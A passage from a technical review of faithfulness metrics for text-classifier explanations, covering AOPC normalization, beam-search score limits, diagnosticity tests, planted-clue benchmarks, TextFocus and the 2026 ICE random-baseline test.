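Both return 1.0 when all four features are present. Because the models are linear, the correct attribution is known: each feature contributes exactly its weight. Removing the features from the largest weight down gives these drops in output:

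| Features removed | Drop in $f_1$ | Drop in $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (AOPC) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Edin and colleagues use the name comprehensiveness for this average. For sufficiency, they remove the smallest weight first, and lower is better. The drops for $f_1$ are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, which average 0.50. For $f_2$ they are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, which average 0.35. The second model scores better on both measures, although both attributions are perfect.

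It wins because it depends mostly on one feature. If $w_{(j)}$ is the weight of the feature removed at step $j$, the output lacks that weight from step $j$ onwards, so

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(N-j+1)\,w_{(j)}$$

In a four-feature model, a large weight removed at the first step counts four times. A model with four equal weights would score 0.625 whatever the ranking, while a model that used only one feature would score 1.0 with a perfect ranking. Edin and colleagues accept that it may be desirable for a model to rely on few features, but they want researchers to measure this separately, for example with entropy, so that it doesn't affect a faithfulness score.

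The effect is large enough that a flawed attribution for one model can score higher than a perfect attribution for another. Suppose an attribution for $f_2$ swaps the top two features and removes $x_4$ before $x_3$. The drops become 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so the AOPC is 0.775, which is higher than the 0.75 of the perfect attribution for $f_1$.

Edin and colleagues suspect that tests that count removals until the prediction changes have the same fault. If the toy models change their prediction when the output falls below 0.5, $f_2$ needs one removal and $f_1$ needs two. The fidelity formula of Crothers and colleagues would then give 0.75 for $f_2$ and 0.50 for $f_1$, although both attributions are again perfect.

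### Interacting features

The second pair of models combines features with OR ($\lor$), which gives 1 if at least one of two features is present, and AND ($\land$), which gives 1 only if both are:

$$f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4)$$

$$f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$$

A positive prediction for a review with both "gorgeous" and "superb" may work like an OR, where either word is enough, and one for "not bad" may work more like an AND, where both words are needed. Such models have no obviously correct attribution, so Edin and colleagues tried every order of deleting the words and recorded the highest and lowest AOPC.

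The best order for $f_3$ removes $x_1$ and $x_2$ first. Removing $x_1$ alone changes nothing because $x_2$ is still there. The four drops are 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, which average 0.60. The lowest score comes from removing one feature from each pair, then the other feature of the weaker pair. This gives drops of 0, 0, 0.3 and 1.0, which average 0.325.

In $f_4$, removing either member of a pair destroys the pair. The best order breaks the stronger pair and then the weaker one, giving drops of 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.925. The worst order removes both members of the weaker pair first, giving drops of 0.3, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.65.

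The table adds the average over all 24 possible orders, which is what random rankings would get in the long run.

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Random order | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$ | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 |
| $f_3$ (OR) | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 |
| $f_4$ (AND) | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 |

The worst possible ranking for $f_4$ scores higher than the best possible ranking for $f_3$, and a random ranking for $f_4$ scores higher than the best possible ranking for $f_1$. Sufficiency has the opposite bias, so every ranking for $f_3$ gets a better sufficiency score than every ranking for $f_4$.

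### Putting the scores on one scale

Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each score by the limits for that model and that text. Normalized AOPC, or NAOPC, is

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\downarrow}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\uparrow} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\downarrow}}$$

where $\mathrm{AOPC}_{\downarrow}$ is the lower limit and $\mathrm{AOPC}_{\uparrow}$ is the upper one. The best ranking gets 1 and the worst gets 0. This is the formula in the last line of the paper's Algorithm 1. The paper's equation 8 instead subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give the best ranking 0 and the worst −1. That must be a misprint, since the normalized scores in the paper are positive numbers such as 0.75.

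On the toy models, the perfect rankings for $f_1$ and $f_2$ both score 1. The flawed ranking for $f_2$ scores (0.775 − 0.35)/0.55, or 0.77, and no longer beats the perfect ranking for $f_1$.

Even after normalization, the average score of a random order depends on the model. It is 0.5 on $f_1$ and $f_2$, 0.33 on $f_3$ and 0.67 on $f_4$. A normalized score of 0.5 is therefore better than chance on the OR model ($f_3$) and worse than chance on the AND model ($f_4$), so an experimenter still needs a random baseline. The formula is also undefined when all rankings score the same, as they do on the model with four equal weights, because the denominator is then zero.

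### Searching for the limits

The exact version of the method computes the AOPC of all $N!$ orders of $N$ tokens, which is 120 orders for five tokens and 479 million for 12. Many orders pass through the same shortened texts, so software that stores the classifier's outputs could find the exact limits by running the classifier once for each combination of present and missing tokens. Twelve tokens have only 4,096 combinations, but 50 tokens have about $10^{15}$, which is too many to run.

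For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which they took from Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. To find the upper limit, the software works as follows:

1. Try removing each token on its own, and keep the $B$ removals with the largest drops. $B$ is the beam size.
2. Extend each of the $B$ partial orders by every token it hasn't yet removed, and add the new drop to the running total.
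3. Keep the $B$ extended orders with the highest totals, and repeat until no tokens are left.
4. Divide the best total by $N$.

A second search keeps the lowest totals and finds the lower limit. Together the two searches need about $BN^2$ runs of the classifier, compared with $N$ runs for an ordinary AOPC.

With a beam of 5, a text of 100 tokens takes about 50,000 runs. Edin and colleagues report that this takes about one minute with BERT on an A100 GPU, and that a text of 512 tokens takes about ten minutes. The algorithm in the first version of their paper, from August 2024, took about two minutes per Yelp review, though half of those reviews have 52 words or fewer. It recomputed the whole AOPC for every candidate order, whereas the later algorithm adds to a running total, which probably explains most of the difference. The limits don't depend on the explanation method, so each text and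 classifier needs only one search for all methods.

A narrow beam can miss the upper limit when features matter only in combination. With $f_3$, removing any single feature changes nothing, so all four features tie at the first step. If a beam of 1 happens to remove $x_3$ first, it removes $x_4$ next, because that lowers the output by 0.3, while removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ would still have no effect. It ends with an AOPC of 0.40 instead of 0.60, and the best ranking would then get a normalized score of 3.67, above the intended maximum of 1. A beam of 3 avoids this error because at least one of the three first removals it keeps must be $x_1$ or $x_2$.

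Something similar may have happened on AG News. In the first version of the paper, Edin and colleagues found that widening the beam from 5 to 50 hardly changed the limits on reviews. They assumed that 5 was enough, but conceded that a still wider beam might bring a sudden jump. When they added AG News for the published version, the limits settled only at a beam of 1,000, which takes about 1.4 million runs for a typical article of 37 words. The articles are shorter than the Yelp reviews, so length doesn't explain why the beam had to be wider. Edin and colleagues suspect that several words have to be removed together before the prediction changes, but they haven't tested this.

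The normalized AOPC paper recommends doubling the beam size until two doublings in a row barely change the limits. This check is sensible, but the limits could still jump at a larger beam size. On short texts, where the exact limits could be computed, a beam size of 5 gave nearly the same rankings as the exact limits.

### The limits of real classifiers

The main experiments cover 12 publicly available classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. Six classify sentiment and were trained on Yelp, IMDB or SST-2, three classify AG News articles, and three classify SNLI sentence pairs. Edin and colleagues tested them on 400 texts from SST-2 and 1,000 from each of the other four data sets. They computed the exact limits on 339 Yelp reviews and 66 SST-2 texts of at most 12 tokens.

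They ran eight explanation methods: LIME, Integrated Gradients, last-layer attention, input × gradient, occlusion, Kernel SHAP, the gradient-based DeepLift, and DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through every component and layer of a transformer. They did not test attention rollout. They replaced removed tokens with MASK in the AOPC test and also used MASK in the explanation methods that need a blank.

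On the short Yelp reviews, the upper limit of AOPC was around 0.3 for RoBERTa trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for BERT trained on Yelp, so an AOPC of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the first classifier but poor for the second. The limits also varied between texts for each classifier.

Differences between classifiers remained after normalization. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for BERT trained on IMDB but only 0.44 for RoBERTa trained on IMDB, and the other methods also did much worse on RoBERTa. Edin and colleagues suggest that this RoBERTa model combines words in ways that break the methods' assumptions, such as that words contribute independently. They say that testing this hypothesis would require studying the model's internals.

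GPT-2 has no MASK token, so Edin and colleagues replaced words with its end-of-text token. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency then came out about the same, so removing the supposedly unimportant words did about as much damage as removing the important ones. They think end-of-text tokens in mid-sentence quickly made the input unlike GPT-2's training text. Rescaling can't correct this, because the searches for the upper and lower limits use the same damaged texts.

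### Rankings before and after normalization

Edin and colleagues then ranked the classifiers by raw and by normalized scores, and did the same for the explanation methods. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the raw and normalized rankings.

| Data set | Classifiers, compr. | Classifiers, suff. | Methods, compr. | Methods, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
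| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A correlation of 0.25 means that 37.5% of the pairs changed order, and a correlation of 0.97 means that 1.5% did. Normalization mostly changes the ranking of classifiers and leaves the ranking of explanation methods as it was. Edin and colleagues slightly overstate this pattern when they call it consistent across all the data sets. On SNLI, the classifiers kept their order on sufficiency while some of the methods changed order, and on SST-2 the two correlations for comprehensiveness are nearly equal. The classifier results for SNLI and AG News are also based on only three classifiers each.

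Normalization had a larger effect on short texts. Edin and colleagues think this is because a classifier ignores most of the words in a long review, so different rankings give similar results at many removal steps, which dilutes the averages.

Edin and colleagues say researchers can use raw AOPC to rank explanation methods for one classifier, but should normalize it before comparing classifiers or judging whether a single score is high. They apply this rule even to classifiers that differ only in their random starting weights. That is probably right, but no two of their 12 classifiers differ only in this way, so the experiments don't show how much the limits vary between training runs.

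### How method rankings can still change

For a single text, normalization can't change the order of the methods, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number. Shanklin and colleagues use this fact when they rewrite faithfulness measures in a common form, since rescaling preserves every ranking if its constants don't depend on the explanation. The correlations for methods are still below 1 because each text has its own limits, so normalization changes how much each text counts in the average.

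Two invented texts are enough to reverse a ranking:

| | Limits | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1, AOPC | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Text 2, AOPC | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Average AOPC | | 0.44 | 0.475 |
| Average NAOPC | | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Q has the higher average raw score because scores can differ far more on the second text, but P has the higher average after normalization because both texts then count equally. Neither average is obviously correct. Raw AOPC gives more weight to texts where the order of removal matters most, while normalized AOPC can turn a difference of 0.09 on the first text into a difference of 0.9.

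Edin and colleagues say they tested too few models, tasks and data sets to rule out cases where comparing methods on one model requires normalization. The raw ranking is safe when one method leads by a wide margin, but a researcher should check both the raw and normalized rankings when results are close.

### LIME and Integrated Gradients against the limits

Edin and colleagues show the scores of LIME and Integrated Gradients only in charts, but Zhou and Shah give the numbers for one of the same classifiers, RoBERTa trained on SST-2. They deleted words instead of masking them and used a zero baseline for Integrated Gradients. Their test sentences averaged 19 words. They also ran a beam search, with a beam of 100, for the ranking with the largest gap between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The ranking it found scored 0.740 on comprehensiveness, which can serve as a rough upper limit, and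 0.020 on sufficiency, which can serve as a rough lower limit.

| Scores | Comprehensiveness | Approximate position between the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.70 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.92 |
| Search | 0.740 | 1.00 |

The last column is only an estimate because it normalizes the averages, when each text's score should be normalized separately, but it makes the scores easier to interpret. LIME's 0.682 is only 0.058 below the best score the search found, though the raw score alone suggests much more room for improvement. Integrated Gradients is well above chance but still clearly behind.

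### Effects on earlier comparisons

Edin and colleagues found 11 studies at leading conferences and journals that compared raw scores across models. Some proposed new architectures or training methods and cited higher scores as evidence that their models were easier to explain. Edin and colleagues didn't repeat the studies, so it isn't known how many of the conclusions would change.

One of the 11 is the study by Hase and colleagues, in which LIME's lead over Integrated Gradients shrank on classifiers trained on incomplete texts. The best scores their search could find also fell on those classifiers. As a share of these best scores, LIME's lead in comprehensiveness averages 49% on the ordinary classifiers and 44% on the others, so most of the decline seems to come from the drop in the best scores. SNLI is the exception, where the share fell from 55% to 37%.

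This correction is crude. It has no lower limits, and on MultiRC, LIME slightly beat the search on the classifier with extra training. It averages over only four cuts, whereas Edin and colleagues remove every token in turn. But it weakens the case that unfamiliar inputs explain a large part of LIME's lead.

The same caution applies to the results of Wang and colleagues on IMDb, where LIME's comprehensiveness was much higher with BERT than with RoBERTa. That gap alone doesn't show that LIME explains RoBERTa less faithfully. LIME also scored worse than Sequential Integrated Gradients on the same RoBERTa classifier, which is better evidence of LIME's faithfulness there because both methods' scores had the same limits.

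Researchers still report unnormalized scores. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that interpret documents, removes features in chunks of equal percentage so that every document has the same number of removal steps. This corrects for length but not for the limits, since $f_1$ and $f_2$ have the same number of steps and still get 0.75 and 0.90. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* averages drops in the logarithm of the probability, without normalizing them. A drop in probability can't exceed the starting probability, but a drop in its logarithm can be arbitrarily large, so the upper limits may differ even more between models.

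## Do deletion metrics measure faithfulness? Tests of the metrics themselves

Normalization puts deletion scores on a common scale, but it can't show that they measure faithfulness. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) used two metrics to score four explanations of a CNN's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Word omission (another name for occlusion) ranked first on sufficiency, and LIME ranked last. Those two positions were reversed on the other metric, the share of tokens that must be removed, starting with the highest-ranked, before the predicted category changes.

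### Real explanations against random ones

To decide which metrics to trust, Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity, the probability that a metric $F$ gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that $u$ scores better than $v$ on the metric $F$. There is no ground truth for which of two explanations is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues used pairs where the answer seemed clear. Each pair had one explanation from a real method and one list of random numbers. They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of data set (SST, IMDB or AG News) and classifier (BERT or a CNN). The real explanations came from LIME, word omission, and two versions each of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, one averaging the embedding entries and the other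 taking the length of the vector they form.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Classifier runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation of scores with output as tokens are restored | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Correlation of scores with single-token effects | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Share of tokens removed before the category changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
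| Whether removing the top token changes the category | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because these metrics had the highest averages and needed only five runs, while the correlation metrics needed one run per token.

The 8.1% in the last row is far below 50% because this test counts ties as failures. Removing one token rarely changes the category, so the real and the random explanation usually both score zero. The metric therefore can't distinguish them on most texts, but this doesn't mean it scores random explanations higher.

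The recommendation is still influential. In June 2026, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* chose comprehensiveness and sufficiency to evaluate LIME and Kernel SHAP, on the grounds that Chan and colleagues had found that these metrics favour more faithful explanations. That is a generous reading, because the result was that the metrics favour the output of explanation methods over random numbers.

### What beating random scores can prove

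A metric that doesn't separate LIME's scores from random numbers is useless, so the test is worth running. But passing it is little evidence that a metric can settle the harder choice between two real methods. On SST with the CNN, the two metrics that disagreed about the cop story had diagnosticities of 71.5% and 63.8%, both well above chance, yet they gave opposite rankings.

The premise that real explanations are more faithful than random ones is also doubtful. Atanasova and colleagues found that input × gradient, averaged over the embedding, did no better than random scores on one of their tasks, and two of the six methods Chan and colleagues used average in the same way. If those two were no better than random, a perfect metric would rate them above random explanations only half the time. Its diagnosticity would then be about 83%, and a higher figure would be a sign of errors in the metric.

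The result also hasn't replicated well. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, measured diagnosticity on four tasks with BERT and related models. Comprehensiveness averaged 39.4% and sufficiency 34.9%, and for Integrated Gradients alone the figures were 42.8% and 36.8%. Two differences in design may explain the gap. Their five explanation methods didn't include LIME or word omission, the two methods in the earlier set that work by removing words. Their versions of the metrics also count any rise in confidence as zero, which creates extra ties.

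The standard metrics ignore how high a token's score is once the token is selected, so Zhao and Aletras proposed soft versions, which keep or blank part of each token's embedding in proportion to its score. They hoped that blanking tokens only partly would also produce fewer out-of-distribution inputs. Average diagnosticity rose to 52.9% for comprehensiveness and 46.2% for sufficiency, which is still close to chance. It also varied widely by task. On AG News, soft comprehensiveness reached 64.9% but soft sufficiency only 29.4%.

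The soft versions can also reward an attribution that doesn't rank the tokens at all. If every token gets the maximum score of 1, soft comprehensiveness blanks the whole text and soft sufficiency keeps all of it, so the attribution gets the best possible result on both. Something similar may have happened with one AG News article, for which Integrated Gradients gave all tokens nearly equal scores. It got 0.997 on soft comprehensiveness and 0.962 on soft sufficiency (higher is better on both), compared with 0.003 and 0.315 for random scores. On the ordinary metrics, the two did about equally well. Zhao and Aletras think the soft metrics handle such cases better because the classifier may have weighed all the tokens equally. That's possible, but uniformly high scores would get the same result whatever the classifier did.

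### The circularity argument

Another objection is that an explanation method can search directly for the attribution with the best score, as Zhou and Shah's beam search does. This applies even to a metric with perfect diagnosticity. Zhou and Shah contrast deletion tests with ordinary accuracy tests, in which the experimenter withholds the correct labels from the model. A deletion metric needs only the text, the classifier and the attribution, and an explanation method has access to all three.

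Some metrics can be maximized without a search. Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion is optimal on two of them: whether removing the top token changes the predicted category, and how well the scores correlate with the effect of removing each token alone. On the correlation metric, occlusion gets 1.000, compared with 0.527 for LIME and 0.369 for Integrated Gradients. This can't be evidence that occlusion is the most faithful of the three, because the metric and the method are the same calculation.

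Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, apply the objection to deletion metrics in general. When AOPC covers a single token, it equals that token's occlusion score. They conclude that a deletion test judges one attribution method against another, so it measures how similar the two are. To demonstrate this, they tested three methods on a BERT classifier for SST-2 and varied how the test removed words. The methods were occlusion, which deletes a word; marginalization, which averages over likely substitutes from a language model; and the phrase-based method of Chen and colleagues. All the tests below modify 20% of the words.

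| Method | AOPC, deleting | AUC, deleting | AOPC, substituting | AUC, substituting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.541 | 0.526 | 0.378 | 0.666 |
| Marginalization | 0.477 | 0.588 | 0.391 | 0.617 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 0.466 | 0.638 | 0.324 | 0.702 |

Higher AOPC and lower AUC are better. Occlusion scores best on both tests that delete words, and marginalization scores best on both that substitute them. Ju and colleagues then made Chen and colleagues' method score best by padding the *unimportant* words instead. The results prove, as they say, that an experimenter can make any of the three methods come out best. But the last change replaces a comprehensiveness test with something closer to a sufficiency test, so that result doesn't cleanly show the effect of the replacement operator.

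### LIME's possible advantage

This objection clearly applies to LIME, which fits its scores to texts with missing words. If the test replaces words the same way LIME does, it comes close to checking LIME's fit on a few more altered copies. The overlap is even greater with infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues discuss alongside comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Infidelity measures how well an attribution approximates changes in the output near the original text, which is nearly what LIME's loss function measures. Integrated Gradients never removes words, so it doesn't have this advantage.

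A method doesn't score highly just because it removes words, though. On Zhou and Shah's RoBERTa classifier, occlusion had a comprehensiveness of 0.509, slightly below Integrated Gradients (0.525) and far below LIME (0.682). Occlusion removes only one word at a time, while LIME uses copies with many words missing, like the texts in the middle of a deletion curve. Any advantage LIME has probably comes from this similarity.

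The circularity argument has a good reply. When someone says that a classifier relied on "gorgeous", they partly mean that it would have been less confident without the word. Any method that measures this directly will do well on a test of it, and it would be strange to hold that against the method. Zhou and Shah see no reason not to use their search as the explanation method if comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the standard. Even the fastest version of their search beat LIME on both metrics, and it took 0.38 seconds per text compared with LIME's 4.75.

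They also looked for signs that the search was only exploiting quirks of the metric it optimised. On a metric it hadn't optimised, it had to remove 25.2% of the tokens to change the predicted category, compared with 28.1% for LIME, 39.6% for Integrated Gradients and 72.3% for random scores. When they added noise to the rankings, the search's comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than that of other methods but stayed the highest. These checks suggest that the search wasn't just exploiting the metric, but they also delete words, so they can't resolve doubts about deletion tests in general.

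I think the reply succeeds for a narrower claim than faithfulness.

 

A high deletion score shows that a method finds words that change the output when a particular operator removes them. Akter (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, likewise treats similar metrics for images as one kind of evidence about what a model relies on, not as the final measure of an explanation.

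A test can also favour Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure that tests for completeness, which Integrated Gradients satisfies automatically, so passing is not evidence that it is more faithful than LIME. LIME's deletion scores are more informative, since LIME can and sometimes does fail deletion tests, but we should discount its lead somewhat because those tests favour it.

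### Agreement between explanation methods

If a deletion test really compares two attribution methods, it is much like the older practice of judging one method by its correlation with others. Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) judged attention weights by how well they correlated with established methods. Abnar and Zuidema similarly supported rollout by its correlation with the effects of blanking single tokens.

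Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, tested whether the established methods agree. They explained 500 texts per data set for each of three trained copies of DistilBERT and compared the methods' full word rankings with Kendall's rank correlation.

| Data set | LIME and Integrated Gradients | LIME and rollout | Integrated Gradients and rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.286 | 0.136 | 0.051 |
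| IMDb | 0.105 | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.179 | 0.268 | 0.189 |
| Quora (question pairs) | 0.141 | 0.162 | 0.057 |
| SNLI | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.165 |

Even the highest value, 0.286, means two methods put only about 64% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On an LSTM, LIME and Integrated Gradients agreed much more closely, at 0.654 on IMDb and 0.497 on SST-2. Some of the disagreement on DistilBERT may be noise, because LIME used only 1,000 copies per text.

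Neely and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using agreement between methods as a measure of quality. When the established methods disagree this much, there is no good reason to treat any one of them as the reference. Rank correlation also gives weight to the order of words that hardly matter. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", every method except Integrated Gradients highlighted "technically", but the average correlation was 0.01. A prediction may also have several legitimate word rankings. And two methods can agree because one is based on the other. Gradient SHAP is based on Integrated Gradients, and the two correlated at 0.39 to 0.55.

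They propose instead that people check whether explanations fit human intuition for the task, in combination with other tests. But this check measures plausibility, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human grading applies.

Agreement between explanations of similar texts is no more reliable as a test of faithfulness. Ju and colleagues discuss an attack that replaced fewer than 10% of a text's words and left the prediction unchanged, but considerably altered how LIME and Integrated Gradients ranked the words. The attackers concluded that the two methods are fragile, but Ju and colleagues suspected that the classifier's reasoning had changed. They built a classifier that first selects a fifth of the words and then classifies the text from those alone, so the words it uses are visible. By replacing 10% of the words, they could make it select a completely different set for 31.8% of SST-2 texts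 without changing its prediction. A faithful explanation would have to change in those cases.

### Planted clues

Some experiments avoid these difficulties by using data for which the correct answer is known. Zhou and Shah gave film-review sentences random labels, then planted clues to those labels. A clue was an added word such as "terrible" or "excellent", an added sentence, or a systematic change to small words, such as making every article "a" for one label and "the" for the other. Only a classifier that uses the clues can do well on such data. In half of the set-ups, they planted clues for one label only.

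They measured precision. If a text has five clue words, precision is the share of them among the five top-ranked words.

| Clue | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient | Search | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word, both labels | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Word, one label | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Sentence, both labels | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Sentence, one label | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
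| Small words, both labels | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Small words, one label | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

LIME beats Integrated Gradients in all six rows on a test that doesn't delete anything. This is good evidence that LIME's lead in deletion tests isn't just a product of its resemblance to them. The plain gradient's results, however, are a reason for caution about deletion scores. Its comprehensiveness on the ordinary classifier was only 0.327, far below that of Integrated Gradients, yet it beats Integrated Gradients at finding planted clues in five of the six rows.

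Tests with planted clues also have limits. Zhou and Shah note that experimenters can test only the kinds of reasoning they know how to induce, and a classifier that depends on one inserted word is simpler than one that weighs a whole review. The search did best relative to the other methods when the clue was a sentence added for one label. Removing that sentence restores an ordinary text of the other label, and Zhou and Shah point out that this set-up closely matches what the deletion metrics compute.

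### TextFocus

In *TextFocus*, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) join texts to make inputs with known answers, much like the Sequence Pointing Game that Wang and colleagues used. Each "mosaic" contains two or four texts in random order, half from the category to be explained and half from other categories. Mariotti and colleagues use only texts that the classifier labels correctly when given each one alone. They assume that evidence for the category lies in its own texts and that evidence against it lies in the others.

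Unlike the pointing game, TextFocus also gives credit for negative scores in the right place. Let $P$ be the total of the positive scores and $N$ the total size of the negative ones, with each text's scores divided by its length. Then

$$\mathrm{TextFocus} = \frac{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{other}}}{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{other}} + P_{\text{other}} + N_{\text{target}}}$$

As printed, the definitions leave the negative totals negative, so they would offset the positive ones; the calculation presumably uses their absolute values. If the target text gets 0.6 in positive scores and 0.1 in negative ones, and the other text gets 0.1 and 0.2, TextFocus is 0.8/1.0, or 0.80. Randomly placed scores give an average TextFocus of about 0.5. As a check, Mariotti and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a model with random weights and got 0.51, compared with 0.91 for the trained model.

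They tested six methods on DistilBERT classifiers for SST-2, IMDB and Emotion, a set of tweets labelled with six emotions. Four methods, including the plain gradient and Gradient SHAP, scored close to 0.5 throughout. The other two were far better:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |

Mariotti and colleagues rank Integrated Gradients first overall, in a ranking that also considers computation. It leads clearly only on Emotion, and LIME is ahead on IMDB. They chose the "unknown" token as the baseline for Integrated Gradients because it had done best on TextFocus with the same three data sets. This gives Integrated Gradients a slight advantage, although the method also did well with the other baselines. LIME does not have the wide lead it had in Lu and Ma's deletion tests. This is consistent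 with deletion tests exaggerating LIME's lead, but the classifiers and settings differ too much to prove it.

The ground truth in TextFocus may be flawed. Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge that a mostly positive review may contain criticism, in which case an attribution method that correctly identifies the criticism gets a lower score. The mosaics also differ from the single texts the classifiers were trained on. The researchers found that swapping the order of the texts hardly changed the results, but this doesn't rule out that the classifier processes a mosaic differently from the same texts on their own.

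A more serious weakness is that TextFocus checks only which text the scores fall on. An attribution that put all its weight on "the" in the right text would get a perfect score. On sentiment data, a dictionary of positive and negative words would probably also score well without using the classifier. A high score may therefore partly reflect plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Metrics tested on edited models

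Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, replaced the random explanations in the diagnosticity test with ones that are wrong for a known reason. They edited facts in a language model to produce one version in which Rihanna is a researcher and another in which she is a lawyer. Both versions should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but an explanation that is correct for one version is wrong for the other. A good metric should give the better score to the explanation that matches the model. They studied explanations that language models write in sentences, so their results don't apply directly to word scores.

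No metric was significantly better than chance on all four tasks with both models. The most reliable metric paraphrases the model's written reasoning. It scored above 50% in all eight measurements, but only five of those results were statistically significant. Another metric replaces the reasoning with dots and measures how much the answer changes. On the fact-checking task, it identified the right explanation 82.4% of the time for Qwen 2.5 and 28.0% for Gemma 2. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, no metric was significantly better than chance. As in Chan and colleagues' test, metrics with only two possible outcomes did worst because of ties. For a metric that cuts the reasoning short, using a graded version raised the result from 3.0% to 75.2% on fact-checking with Qwen.

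The edits didn't always work, which weakens some of these results. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to its supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. On the analogy task, the models did so less than half the time, so a metric's low score there may reflect failed edits rather than a flaw in the metric.

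## Comparison with random words: the 2026 ICE study

The March 2026 Intervention-Consistent Explanation (ICE) study uses random sets of words to judge explanations, one text at a time, whereas Chan and colleagues used random scores to judge metrics. In ICE, an explanation does well if its top words preserve the classifier's prediction better than nearly all random sets of the same size.

Comparisons with random words are older than ICE. Madsen and colleagues describe a 2017 erasure metric based on the idea that removing important tokens should hurt a model's performance more than removing random ones. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) matched its random baseline to the average number of tokens its explanations selected. ICE matches the number for each text and adds a significance test.

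### How the test works

For each text, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. Keep the 20% of tokens that the explanation scores highest.
2. Delete the other tokens, or fill their places with other words, and run the classifier.
3. Normalise the result by the classifier's output for an empty input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 50 or 100 random sets with the same number of tokens.

If $R$ is the set of tokens kept and $\varnothing$ is the empty input, the normalised score is

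$$\frac{f(R) - f(\varnothing)}{f(x) - f(\varnothing)}$$

In the study's example, the classifier gives a probability of 0.78 for the full text, 0.50 for the empty input and 0.72 for the top fifth of the tokens alone. The score is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79, so these tokens recover most of the increase in probability from the empty input to the full text. When other words replace the removed tokens, the same explanation scores only 0.39, a probability of about 0.61.

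Neither number means much until the random sets have scores too. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, and the p-value is roughly the share that do at least as well. If three of 100 random sets match or beat the explanation, its win rate is 97% and its p-value is about 0.03. (Many tests of this kind count the explanation as one more set, which would give 4/101, or 0.04.)

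ICE uses the original classifier, whereas F-Fidelity fine-tunes a copy. ICE's random sets produce fragments about as unfamiliar to the classifier as the explanation's fragment. Unfamiliar input should therefore lower both scores, and the comparison between them remains informative.

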